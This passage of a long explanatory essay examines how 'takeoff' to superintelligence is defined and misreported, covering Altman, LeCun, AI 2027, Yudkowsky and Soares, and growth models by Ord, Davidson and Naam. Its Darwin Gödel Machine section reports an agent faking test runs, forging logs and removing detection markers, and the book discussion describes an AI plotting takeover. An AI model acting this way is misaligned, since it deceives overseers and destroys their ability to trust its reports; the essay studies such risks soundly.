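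A month or so after the essay, Altman repeated his two-by-two grid in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?* quotes him calling a slow takeoff with short timelines "the most likely good world" and adding that OpenAI had organised itself to have the greatest impact in that world. In the essay he had called it the *safest* of the four boxes, which is a slightly different claim. A moderately safe future can be the most likely good one simply because it is more likely to happen, so someone could accept what Altman told Fridman and still prefer longer timelines.

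The write-up of the interview credits Altman with taking Yudkowsky's warnings seriously but objects to learning by trial and error. It argues that reducing the number of situations with only one chance is not enough if even one remains. The objection applies to a slow takeoff as much as to a fast one, because gradual progress does not guarantee that every mistake will be recoverable.

Critics also doubted OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the company to an oil firm that has no regrets about drilling, plans to continue, and promises to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite later date. Even a sincere firm might let its profits persuade it to wait for a final proof of danger that never came. One reader who had tried several times to explain the reconstructed argument to people expected most of them to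 assume it was motivated reasoning, whatever its merits.

This suspicion grew in early 2024, after reports that Altman was trying to raise money for a huge expansion of chip production. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* contrasted those plans with his essay. If the reason for hurrying was to reach AGI before spare computing power piled up, it seems odd to also multiply the supply of chips. Altman could answer that chips create an overhang only if they sit waiting for a better algorithm, and that developers would use his chips as soon as they arrived. That answer is only partly satisfactory, because a discovery could still let developers move chips from other work to the new system.

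That critic had recently written about AI for the magazine Jacobin, and explained takeoff correctly in one sentence, as the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, which some people think could take "months, weeks, days, or even hours". The next sentence presents the danger as something people infer from the speed. This explanation is barely longer than CNBC's definition, so brevity is a poor excuse for the glossary's mistake. CNBC also ended its quotation from Altman just before he says he hopes for early AGI and a slow takeoff. Its readers saw only that AGI might come early or late and that takeoff might be slow or fast. Reading his preference might have led some of them to wonder how takeoff could be slow if it was already too late.

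### LeCun and the "ridiculous" scenario

CNBC's glossary illustrated "foom" with a tweet by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He mocked the person he was addressing for seeming to believe in the hard takeoff "foom" scenario, which he called ridiculous. The example accurately reflected LeCun's usage, but readers new to the word would have learned it from a critic, as the name of a mistaken idea.

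LeCun argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter in the spring of 2023. The discussion under *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* quotes LeCun as writing that the hard takeoff scenario "is utterly impossible". Elsewhere he wrote of a "Yuddite-style" hard takeoff, a pun on Yudkowsky's name and the Luddites. He thought nobody could usefully discuss the dangers until there was a plausible design for human-level AI, and that developers would not deploy such a system if they failed to make it safe. He also thought people could manage AI systems much as the law manages corporations, which are already more capable than any one person.

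Yudkowsky replied that corporations are a poor guide because people's thinking combines poorly. He argued that all of Meta's employees with spears could overrun one defender with a spear, but when the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a huge team led by four grandmasters, Kasparov won. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that everyone at Meta combined would exceed the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. By this argument, a single machine might outdo any organisation. One commenter who found Yudkowsky's case more cogent still objected that chess allows only one move at a time, while in most economic work, as in an army, more people can do more things at once. Yudkowsky's reply addressed how capable one mind could become, but gave LeCun no new reason to think that a machine would get there in hours.

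A more moderate commenter was "a bit sympathetic" to LeCun and considered Yudkowsky's most extreme version of a hard takeoff very unlikely, but thought "utterly impossible" was too strong even for that version. The commenter put the chance of a takeoff lasting months at more than 10 percent, depending on the definition, and suspected that LeCun was dismissing this too without saying so. "Hard takeoff" can mean anything from minutes to a few years, so someone who ridicules the shortest version may seem to have addressed them all.

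LeCun's reassurance about safety depends partly on his view of speed. If developers are going to notice that a system is dangerous and stop, the signs have to appear early enough for them to act, which is much easier in a takeoff lasting ten years than in one lasting a weekend. The commenter thought the amount of warning was a more useful thing for experts to argue about than most of what the two men had discussed. Another participant complained instead that people attach too much importance to speed, since AI could ruin society just as completely by acting slowly, through ordinary economic incentives and with humans apparently in charge throughout.

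In the press, LeCun's remarks were mostly about danger. AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes him calling the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". In 2024, according to TechSpot's *Meta AI chief Yann LeCun calls AI apocalypse*, he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea that AI could become smart enough to threaten humanity was "complete B.S." Neither remark is about foom, since AI might take over after a slow takeoff, and a fast one might do no harm. But he had used nearly the same language about a hard takeoff, and a reader who knew him only from the news could reasonably have concluded that "foom" was just his word for believing in an AI apocalypse, which is roughly how CNET defined it.

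### Cases without a count

Nobody appears to have published a content analysis that measures how often news reports confuse takeoff speed with arrival dates or with catastrophe. Counting uses of "takeoff" would not measure this, because CNBC's glossary and the Jacobin writer's criticism both contain the word and only one of them explains it properly. Researchers would have to sample articles and record whether each used the term for a duration, a date or an outcome. They would also have to account for copying, since CNET's definition appears on several websites but came from one newsroom.

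The evidence for 2023 and 2024 is therefore a handful of cases, and people tend to collect cases in which something has gone wrong. The CNBC and CNET entries show that a serious misreading reached large general audiences and, at CNET, lasted for years. They can't show that the misreading was typical of the news or that readers remembered the entries.

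## 2025, forecasts by year and claims of a fast takeoff in the press

In his January 2025 blog post "Reflections", Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident" it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood the term. He also wrote that the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision, might "join the workforce" in 2025. He gave a date only for the agents, but TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) combined the two claims and reported that he expected AGI in 2025.

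TechRadar also told readers that AGI is "also known as superintelligence". If the two were the same, takeoff would take no time, because superintelligence would arrive on the day AGI did. The writer probably didn't intend to claim anything about speed. The article later quotes Altman as saying OpenAI is turning its aim "beyond that, to superintelligence in the true sense of the word", which makes sense only if the two are different.

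Other outlets read the same post more carefully. VentureBeat (2025) noted that Altman had put no timeline on AGI in it, and BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* said AGI wouldn't necessarily come that year. Time did best, giving a date for AGI and a rough idea of what would follow without suggesting that one determined the other. It cited a Bloomberg interview in which Altman said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, and separately quoted his December 2024 prediction of "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence".

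### How long is a long continuation?

Altman's other remarks put loose limits on that continuation. In September 2024 he had written that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Fortune (2024) took this to mean between 2,000 and 5,000 days, which runs from March 2030 to June 2038. If AGI arrived during Trump's term, between January 2025 and January 2029, the gap between AGI and superintelligence could be as short as 14 months or as long as 13 years. Even the shortest gap is far longer than a weekend, though Altman never did this calculation himself and might not accept it.

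Fortune concluded from the number of days that he was "not predicting overnight changes". That is a fair comment on how soon superintelligence would come, but the change itself could still be sudden, since a machine could go from human level to superintelligence on the last of 2,000 days.

Around the turn of the year, Altman also said that a fast takeoff seemed more possible to him than it had a couple of years earlier. He suggested a small number of years rather than a decade. Three years could fit both this description and the "long continuation", though the two sound contradictory, because it is long for a company planning its products and very short for a change of that size. He had been talking about speed, so the more natural reading is that he meant how long takeoff would last, but a listener who caught only the number could easily have thought he meant when it would come. If he meant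 duration, he had moved some way from the combination of short timelines and slow takeoff that he had called the safest in 2023.

Altman also posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." According to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet*, he explained that it was either about whether we live in a simulation or about the impossibility of knowing when "the critical moment in the takeoff" happens. Fox Business added that "takeoff" probably refers to the point where the singularity begins. That reading makes takeoff a single moment, which could hardly be slow, whereas Altman had written about a moment *within* takeoff.

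Two weeks after "Reflections", rumours spread online that OpenAI had already built AGI in secret. Altman denied it and asked people to calm down. The headline of *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) refers to the "brink of superintelligence", while the summary beneath it refers to AGI. Readers would have had trouble telling which of the two he was denying, and whether there was supposed to be a stage between them.

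### A gentle singularity at 120 times the speed

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He said that agents had arrived in 2025, that systems capable of novel insights would probably follow in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might come in 2027. He thought humanity was "close" to superintelligence, but gave no date for it or for AGI, and did not say how long the takeoff would last.

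In 2023 Sam Altman had discussed takeoff as the passage from the first AGI to its successors. By June 2025 he thought it had already begun, though he was not yet willing to announce an AGI. He cited systems "smarter than people in many ways" and scientists who said that AI had made them two or three times more productive. The earlier start makes the takeoff longer. It would last between about five and thirteen years, measured from June 2025 to the range implied by his "few thousand days".

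"Gentle" seems to describe the feel and shape of the change. Altman expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit", along "one smooth curve". In 2023, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* observed that he usually talked only about a slow takeoff rather than a slow and continuous one. In 2025 he said a good deal about continuity but nothing definite about slowness, and few people would call the pace he imagined slow. He imagined doing a decade's research in a year or even a month, which is 10 or 120 times the normal pace, and wondered whether people might solve high-energy physics one year and start colonising space the next.

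Altman wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is true of a plain exponential, but such a curve, like Kurzweil's, has no special point at which takeoff could start. That is a problem for his essay, which opens by saying that takeoff has started. The feedback loops he described would also change the curve. If ability had been doubling every year and AI made research ten times faster, the doubling time might fall to about five weeks, which people would notice even if progress stayed smooth.

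The Debrief's *We Are Past the Event Horizon* reported Altman's message as "the Singularity is Here" and had him saying that machines now exceed human capabilities. He had written only that they did so in many ways and that superintelligence was close. His metaphor is partly to blame. Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can get back out, but the singularity lies further in, a distinction a headline writer could easily miss.

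Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, was more careful, placing Altman in the slow, or at least "slowish", takeoff camp and explaining that Altman was mainly describing human researchers who use AI to build better AI. But Kahn, too, defined takeoff as "the moment AI begins to self-improve", and mentioned slow and fast takeoffs without explaining how a moment could be slow or fast.

Kahn thought new research might support Altman, and described a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the researcher Jeff Clune. It works roughly like this:

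1. A coding agent, meaning a language model together with the program that directs it, takes a programming test.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own performance, proposes one change to its program and rewrites the code accordingly.
3. The new version takes the test. If it works at all, it goes into an archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.
4. The process repeats from any version in the archive, so a change that looked useless at first can still lead somewhere.

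After 80 generations, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a common test of programming, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On another test, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements held when the researchers switched to a different language model, so the agent had probably found generally better ways of working rather than tricks that suited one model.

This is evidence that an AI system can improve part of itself, which gives some support to Altman's claim that a process had started. It is much weaker evidence about speed. The agent rewrote the program around the language model but not the model itself, and the test doesn't show whether the gains would have grown, shrunk or stopped over another 80 generations. Some of the agent's apparent progress was fake. It sometimes claimed to have run checks on its code that it hadn't run, and forged the logs. When the researchers rewarded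 it for doing this less, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the problem. Kahn accepted that we may be past the event horizon but doubted that the rest would be gentle, which seems about right.

### Nine months in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, published on 3 April, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave the figure that Altman had left out. The scenario follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, from the unreliable agents of mid-2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. It draws on trend extrapolations, war games and expert advice. The team complained that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and tried to be as concrete as they could.

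The important threshold is the "superhuman coder". On a podcast from Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, co-author Eli Lifland explained this as an AI that is as good as the best human programmer but much faster and cheaper. He expected it to raise the productivity of AI research by a significant amount. The milestones then follow quickly:

| Milestone in the scenario | Date | Months after the superhuman coder |
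|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 0 |
| AI better than any human at AI research | About August 2027 | 5 |
| AI vastly better than any human at AI research | November 2027 | 8 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 9 |

*Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's announcement of the project, gives a slightly different timeline, in which the intelligence explosion passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Takeoff from human level therefore lasts between six and nine months.

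That is a fast takeoff in most current usage, but it isn't overnight. Bostrom, who reserved "fast" for minutes, hours or days, would have called it moderate. Alexander himself had once described a hard takeoff as taking about a month. On Christiano's economic test, the scenario would count as fast if world output doubled during 2028, because ordinary growth over the previous four years would have added only about 12 percent.

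The scenario also includes well over a year of fairly ordinary progress, with agents improving gradually through 2025 and 2026, before the superhuman coder appears. A reader who counted the whole story as takeoff would put its length at about two and a half years instead of nine months.

The year in the title was the most likely single year, at least for Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, but his median forecast was 2028, and other members of the team had later medians. The most likely year can come before the median. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2027, 20 percent that it arrives in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, and 45 percent spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50 percent until 2029. This forecaster could sincerely write a scenario about 2027 and still think that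 AGI probably wouldn't arrive by the end of that year.

*AI 2027* called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the decade, which could be three years later than the date in its title. The New York Times used the earlier date in the title of its interview with Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the paper: "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination."

People soon began to check the scenario against events. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* reviewed its milestones after nine months and concluded that problems with making AI behave as intended were appearing before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. This kind of check can't test the length of takeoff, because takeoff doesn't begin in the scenario until March 2027. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his dates back. Its headline, about an expert delaying the timeline for AI's possible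 destruction of humanity, accurately presented this as news about a timeline.

AI 2027 could turn out to be wrong about the date of takeoff, its duration or both. If the superhuman coder appeared in March 2029 and superintelligence in December 2029, the scenario's dates would be two years too early, but its nine-month takeoff would be right. If the coder arrived on schedule in March 2027 but superintelligence only in December 2032, AI 2027 would have been right about when takeoff started and badly wrong about its speed, since it would have lasted 69 months. "AI 2027 was wrong" could describe either result, but somebody preparing for an intelligence explosion would want to know whether the extra time would come before takeoff or during it.

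### Whether everyone has to die quickly

Two books on the subject, James Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion: When AI Beats Humans at Everything* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out on 16 September 2025. Barrat's title uses the old term, and his subtitle describes a level of ability. The San Francisco Chronicle reviewed the two together as books that "foretell doom".

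The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a conditional statement about superintelligence, with no date or speed. Their main argument doesn't obviously need either, since it could also be true of a machine that took thirty years to develop. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than design them, that training produces strange preferences nobody chose, and that a superintelligence with such preferences would use the world's resources for its own ends.

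Speed matters more to their claim that humanity gets only one try. People can correct the mistakes of an AI too weak to take over, but the precautions that worked on it have to work the first time on an AI strong enough to take over. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine Asterisk, argued that the claim relies on a fast takeoff, which they no longer spend much time defending. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from many systems almost as capable as the dangerous one. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar criticism. He thought sudden, large leaps in intelligence now looked unlikely, though AI might well go from automating AI research to superintelligence within months or years.

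Max Harms, a researcher at the institute that Soares leads, replied to Collier that the argument doesn't depend on foom. Even if AI abilities rise smoothly, he argued, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity if it tried, and people will be relying on methods they have tested only on systems that couldn't.

Harms is right that a first such system exists at any speed. But a test on a system that is 99 percent as capable is more useful than a test on one that is 10 percent as capable, and a long takeoff should give researchers more of these nearly as capable systems to test and more time to study them. Yudkowsky and Soares can get from "one try" to near-certain death in a slow takeoff only if lessons from weaker systems also carry over badly, perhaps because a system behaves differently once it knows it can win. That may be true, but it is a claim about AI's behaviour that the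 speed of takeoff doesn't settle. So the book's argument doesn't strictly require a sudden takeoff, although its confidence would be easier to justify with one.

The story in the middle of the book isn't an overnight intelligence explosion either. An AI called Sable begins to plot against its developers during a single long run on a set of mathematical problems, but it takes much longer to become a superintelligence. It still has to gather money, computers and human helpers, and it puts off building a smarter successor because it can't be sure that the successor would share its goals.

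### Who said overnight

Altman and *AI 2027*, whose forecasts were widely covered that year, described takeoffs of months or years. New Zealand Listener's *How to speak AI* (2025), published in the same month as Altman's essay, still described a sudden one. It explained foom by writing that "one moment you have a clever chatbot", and the next something far beyond human comprehension. This only mildly exaggerates what Yudkowsky meant in 2008 by "weeks or hours", but it was badly out of date as a guide to 2025 forecasts, and the entry did not mention this.

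In *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, the commentator daveshap treats fast takeoff as science fiction. According to daveshap, Yudkowsky coined the term in the early 2000s to mean a change over days or even hours, Skynet and *The Terminator* "clearly" inspired the idea, and nobody with technical education or hands-on experience thinks such a takeoff is remotely feasible.

The part about duration is roughly right. The part about coinage might be too, but daveshap gives no source for it, and Vinge was using "hard takeoff" by about 2003 without saying where he found it. The claim about Skynet is much weaker. Good described an explosive loop of machines designing better machines in 1962, 22 years before the first *Terminator* film, and Yudkowsky's 2008 argument was about compounding improvements and did not require a machine to become sentient. Science fiction supplied some of the imagery, as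 Vinge's use of "Blood Music" shows. But Skynet is a poor example of an overnight takeoff, because in the 1991 sequel it becomes self-aware on 29 August, 25 days after it goes online.

The claim about technical people is too sweeping. Bostrom, who has a degree in computational neuroscience, took a takeoff of minutes to days seriously enough to devote much of a book to it. "No one" is hard to establish, and daveshap cites no survey, though many AI researchers surely find the idea absurd, as LeCun did.

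daveshap instead believes in a "modern" fast takeoff lasting about three years. The evidence is a measure from the research organisation METR, which tracks how long a task takes a skilled human when AI can complete it half the time. Using a curve that steepens over time, daveshap projects tasks of more than 850 hours by mid-2027 and nearly 60,000 hours by mid-2028, or about five months and thirty years of full-time work. Task length would have to double roughly every two months to grow that much in a year. Curves of this kind are very sensitive to the few most recent points, so the projection deserves considerable caution. It also describes only a rate of improvement, so estimating how long takeoff lasts would require deciding what length of task counts as superintelligence.

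According to daveshap, "fast takeoff" has become nearly useless because it can mean anything from an escape within minutes to a few years of rapid progress. "Slow takeoff" is no clearer. Some sceptics, daveshap writes, use it to mean that true AGI is decades away. That is a forecast of when takeoff would start, and a sceptic who held it could still expect takeoff to finish within a week.

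## 2025 and 2026, what growth would count as an intelligence explosion

The word "explosion" can refer to the shape of a growth curve or only to its speed. A curve that steepens over time, like the one daveshap fitted to METR's data, can look explosive without ever reaching infinity. Exponential growth can also be too slow to feel like an explosion. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, gave the example in a blog post of a savings account that pays 1 percent interest. The balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double, and nobody would call that a "wealth explosion". An AI whose ability doubled every week would also grow exponentially, and most people probably would call that an explosion.

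### Exponential, doubly exponential and vertical

Let A be a measure of an AI system's ability, t the time in years, and dA/dt the rate at which A is rising. The constant k sets the pace, and ln is the natural logarithm. These rules look similar but lead to very different futures:

- dA/dt = k · A gives exponential growth. Ability rises by the same percentage every year.
- dA/dt = k · A · ln A gives doubly exponential growth. The percentage keeps rising, but ability is still finite on every future date.
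- dA/dt = k · A² gives hyperbolic growth. The percentage rises so quickly that the curve becomes vertical at a finite date (a "vertical asymptote"), and ability passes every finite level before then.

In the table, ability always starts at 2. The constant k is about 0.69 for the first two curves and 0.125 for the hyperbolic one.

| Year | Exponential: A = 2 × 2^t | Doubly exponential: A = 2^(2^t) | Hyperbolic: A = 8 / (4 − t) |
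|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 30 | 31,200 | 80 |
| 3.9999 | 32 | 65,500 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 32 | 65,536 | No finite value |
| 5 | 64 | 4.3 billion | – |

Only the hyperbolic curve becomes vertical, but it is the slowest of the three for the first three years. It overtakes the doubly exponential curve only about an hour before the end of the fourth year. Somebody who compared the three systems in year 3 would have had no reason to worry most about the hyperbolic one.

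Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite by a certain date, as doubly exponential growth is. The two can seem the same because economists who model self-improvement often use the rule dA/dt = k · A^p, where p is a fixed power. Under that rule, growth is exponential if p is exactly 1 and becomes infinite by a certain date if p is any higher. Ray Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the singularity, did not expect one in the mathematical sense. He preferred the doubly exponential rule because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

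Reports that AI progress is accelerating are therefore weak evidence that the curve will become vertical. Suppose ability grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third, and so on. After a year it is about 310 times its starting level, but even if the pattern continues, it never becomes infinite.

### How long each loop takes

The equations above treat feedback as instantaneous. In practice, a company has to train a model, test it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this loop takes the *generation time*, and his main result is that a curve cannot become vertical unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero.

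Suppose each loop doubles an AI's ability. In one case, every loop takes six months. In the other, the first loop takes six months and each later loop takes half as long as the one before.

| Loops completed | Ability (start = 1) | Time taken, fixed six-month loop | Time taken, each loop half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4 | 12 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 8 | 18 months | 10.5 months |
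| 10 | 1,024 | 5 years | 12 months less about 9 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10 years | 12 months less about 30 seconds |

If every round of improvement takes six months, only 20 rounds fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite however large the improvements are. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, the times are 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which never add up to more than 12. An unlimited number of rounds then fits into one year, and the curve becomes vertical at the end of it, even if each round adds a single point to the AI's score instead of doubling it.

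For a vertical curve, Ord requires that the lengths of all the loops add up to a finite time and that the improvements add up to an infinite amount. Loops can keep getting shorter without meeting the first condition. If the first loop took six months, the second half as long, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long and so on, the total would pass 12 months on the fourth loop and keep growing without limit.

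The halving loop resembles a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. He imagined AIs designing faster computers and then running on them. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the next would take one year, the next six months, and so on, so all the doublings would happen within four years.

The twentieth loop in the table would last only about 30 seconds. A company would have to design, train and install a new AI in that time, which seems impossible. Ord thinks some loops in AI research take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the program that directs it, but that these soon run out of things to improve if the model itself stays the same. Designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print circuits on chips can take decades.

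A minimum loop time would prevent a mathematical singularity, but progress could still be very fast. Suppose each loop takes half as long as the last, as before, but none can take less than a week. After about 50 weeks, the AI has completed five loops and its ability is 32 times its starting level. From then on its ability doubles every week, which is ordinary exponential growth, and ten weeks later it is about 33,000 times the starting level. Ord finds a sequence like this plausible, with progress speeding up as machines take over the research, settling into a much steeper exponential and finally levelling off. He also thinks that a constant tenfold speed-up, which wouldn't change the shape of the curve, could be dangerous because it would bring a decade of progress every year.

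He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times. This seems sensible, because generation time is much easier to define than intelligence, and a company presumably knows how long it takes to train a model.

A curve can also become vertical just because of what it measures. Suppose an AI has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake in any hour of work, so it averages 100 hours between mistakes. If the chance falls to 0.1 percent, the average rises to 1,000 hours. If it falls to zero, the average is infinite, even though the AI has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of work. Ord thinks METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete is somewhat like this. Reaching a vertical line on METR's chart would be a remarkable achievement, but the system would not be infinitely intelligent, and it might still be worse than people at learning on the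 job or having original ideas.

### Research that pays for itself

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, asked whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion by improving software alone, without new chips. As in Shulman's 2008 model of emulations, better software would let the same chips run a larger research staff. The outcome depends on whether the staff grows fast enough to keep up with the increasing difficulty of the research.

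Davidson measures this with a number, *r*. *The AI explosion might never happen*, a post on LessWrong, defines *r* as the number of times the level of software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Progress speeds up only if *r* is greater than 1.

Suppose AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and the first doubling of software takes six months. The research staff is now twice as large. If *r* is 2, the next doubling requires the total amount of research to grow by a factor of 1.41, which takes the larger staff about four months. If *r* is ½, the total has to grow fourfold, which takes them a year.

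| Value of *r* | Length of the first four doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months | About 20 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 and 6 months | 5 years |
| ½ | 6, 12, 24 and 48 months | More than 500 years |

A fairly small difference in *r* can determine whether growth explodes or fizzles out. *r* is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and because the easiest ideas tend to be found first. It can also change over time. According to the LessWrong post, returns should worsen before software gets anywhere near infinity, so an actual explosion might start in the top row and end in the bottom one.

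In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how much progress would follow if AI fully automated AI research. They gave a probability of about 60 percent that software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress meant a year at the recent rate, which came from both more computing power and better software. Any growth in computing power during the explosion would add to the estimated progress.

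All of these outcomes fit a takeoff lasting months, and none requires a curve to become vertical. They could still transform AI research. The paper describes AI researchers who each think 120 times as fast as a person and outperform the top human expert by about three times as much as that expert outperforms a median one. Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in its specific numbers.

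The estimates of *r* are weak too. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds suggestive but very uncertain evidence that returns are high enough for progress to accelerate. It argues that the existing estimates use poor data and unsuitable models, and that researchers should run experiments designed to answer the question. One reader would rather study what stops AI from doing the necessary research tasks, such as its need for enormous amounts of data.

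Another objection is that research also requires experiments, which need chips. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them spent thinking and half waiting for results. AI that thinks 100 times as fast would reduce the thinking to half a day, but the project would still take 50.5 days. Adding more AI researchers without adding chips could make the queue for experiments longer. Davidson could reply that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. How much this helps depends on whether small experiments are a reliable guide to large models. If researchers can only test an idea by training a full-size model, the supply of chips will limit their progress.

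*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, argues that friction grows as companies add computing power and AI agents, because the agents increasingly repeat one another's work. It also cites the "complexity brake" described by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. In Forethought's terms, both are reasons to expect a low *r*.

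Training data might also limit the loop. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) explains that AI can write its own practice problems in mathematics and coding, where machines can check the answers, but other work is harder to practise this way. The article applies "foom" to a scenario in which AI takes less than a year to go from automating its own improvement to being able to transform the world. That can be much longer than the takeoff Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008.

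Ord argues that Davidson's model may instead underestimate the speed of progress, because it leaves out AI becoming cleverer. The model measures how efficiently AI does research that people could already do, so it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence.

### Naam's missing factor of 5 to 10

In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam wrote in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". Though sceptical of an intelligence explosion, Naam expects extremely rapid progress and thinks that AI will one day improve itself without human help.

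A loop sustains itself when each improvement leads to another at least as large, the condition Fermi's reactor met in Yudkowsky's 2008 comparison. If a strength of 1 marks that point, a loop that falls short by a factor of 5 to 10 has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Suppose people make 100 points of progress. At a strength of 0.2, those lead to 20 more points, then 4, then 0.8, and the total approaches 125. At 0.1, it approaches 111. These totals are illustrative and don't come from Naam. With a shortfall this large, AI would be a useful assistant, but progress would gradually stop if people stopped working.

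Smith later summarised Naam's case in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Naam argued that AI could automate only short stretches of research, that each gain in ability would produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and that further acceleration would need exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was speeding up.

Naam based the claim about short stretches on OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86 percent of the time. He estimated that they succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. For the same success rate, results on general benchmarks implied tasks of about four hours for one recent OpenAI model, 16 times as long. *AI 2027* had implied about 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times as long. Naam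 accepted that the tasks were different, but he thought the gap was too large for that difference to explain fully.

Longer research projects contain many such tasks in a row. If a project has 20 steps, each with an 86 percent chance of success, and the AI can't repair its mistakes, it will complete the project only about 5 percent of the time. This supports Naam's view that AI was not close to running research alone. But if the chance of success at each step rose to 99 percent, the AI would complete 82 percent of projects, so the gap Naam found could close quite suddenly.

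The best reply to his 5 to 10 is similarly that a loop's present strength is a poor guide to its later strength. Suppose AI works 100 times as fast as people on the tasks it can do. If it does 90 percent of the research, the remaining human work limits the project to about 9 times its old speed. At 99 percent the limit is about 50 times, and at 100 percent it is 100 times. Automating the last tenth of the work therefore adds more speed than automating the first nine tenths, much as Yudkowsky had argued about Engelbart. Ord's mathematics also supports this reply, because nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from returns measured over a limited range.

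The reply does not address diminishing returns, which would continue after AI had automated everything. Findings by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support Naam on that point. According to Smith, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress took more resources than the last, and they concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration now looks weaker, because METR reported in the autumn that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, and guessed that this was mostly because of AI.

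Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that AI research is a lot like mathematics, where within about three years models went from struggling to add four-digit numbers to solving a famous open problem. Naam agrees that AI is becoming superhuman in formal mathematics, and thinks this is because machines can check proofs and so produce unlimited training data. He and Patel therefore seem to disagree mainly about how much of AI research a machine can check. A machine can easily measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but it would be much harder for it to judge whether a research programme is worth two years of a company's time.

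Naam wrote that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data. His figure of 5 to 10 is much more useful as a description of the loop in mid-2026 than as a forecast for 2028.

### Weak and strong recursion

In November 2026 Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but wrote that the views were his own, distinguished two things people call recursive self-improvement. In *weak recursion*, a technology is an important input into making better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In *strong recursion*, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. Ball thinks this has never happened, even with people, who pass on knowledge to their children but do not design better brains for them.

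Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which is close to Ball's strong recursion. It adds, "We are not there yet." Ord's definition includes both kinds, so a company could truthfully say it has recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense but not in Anthropic's.

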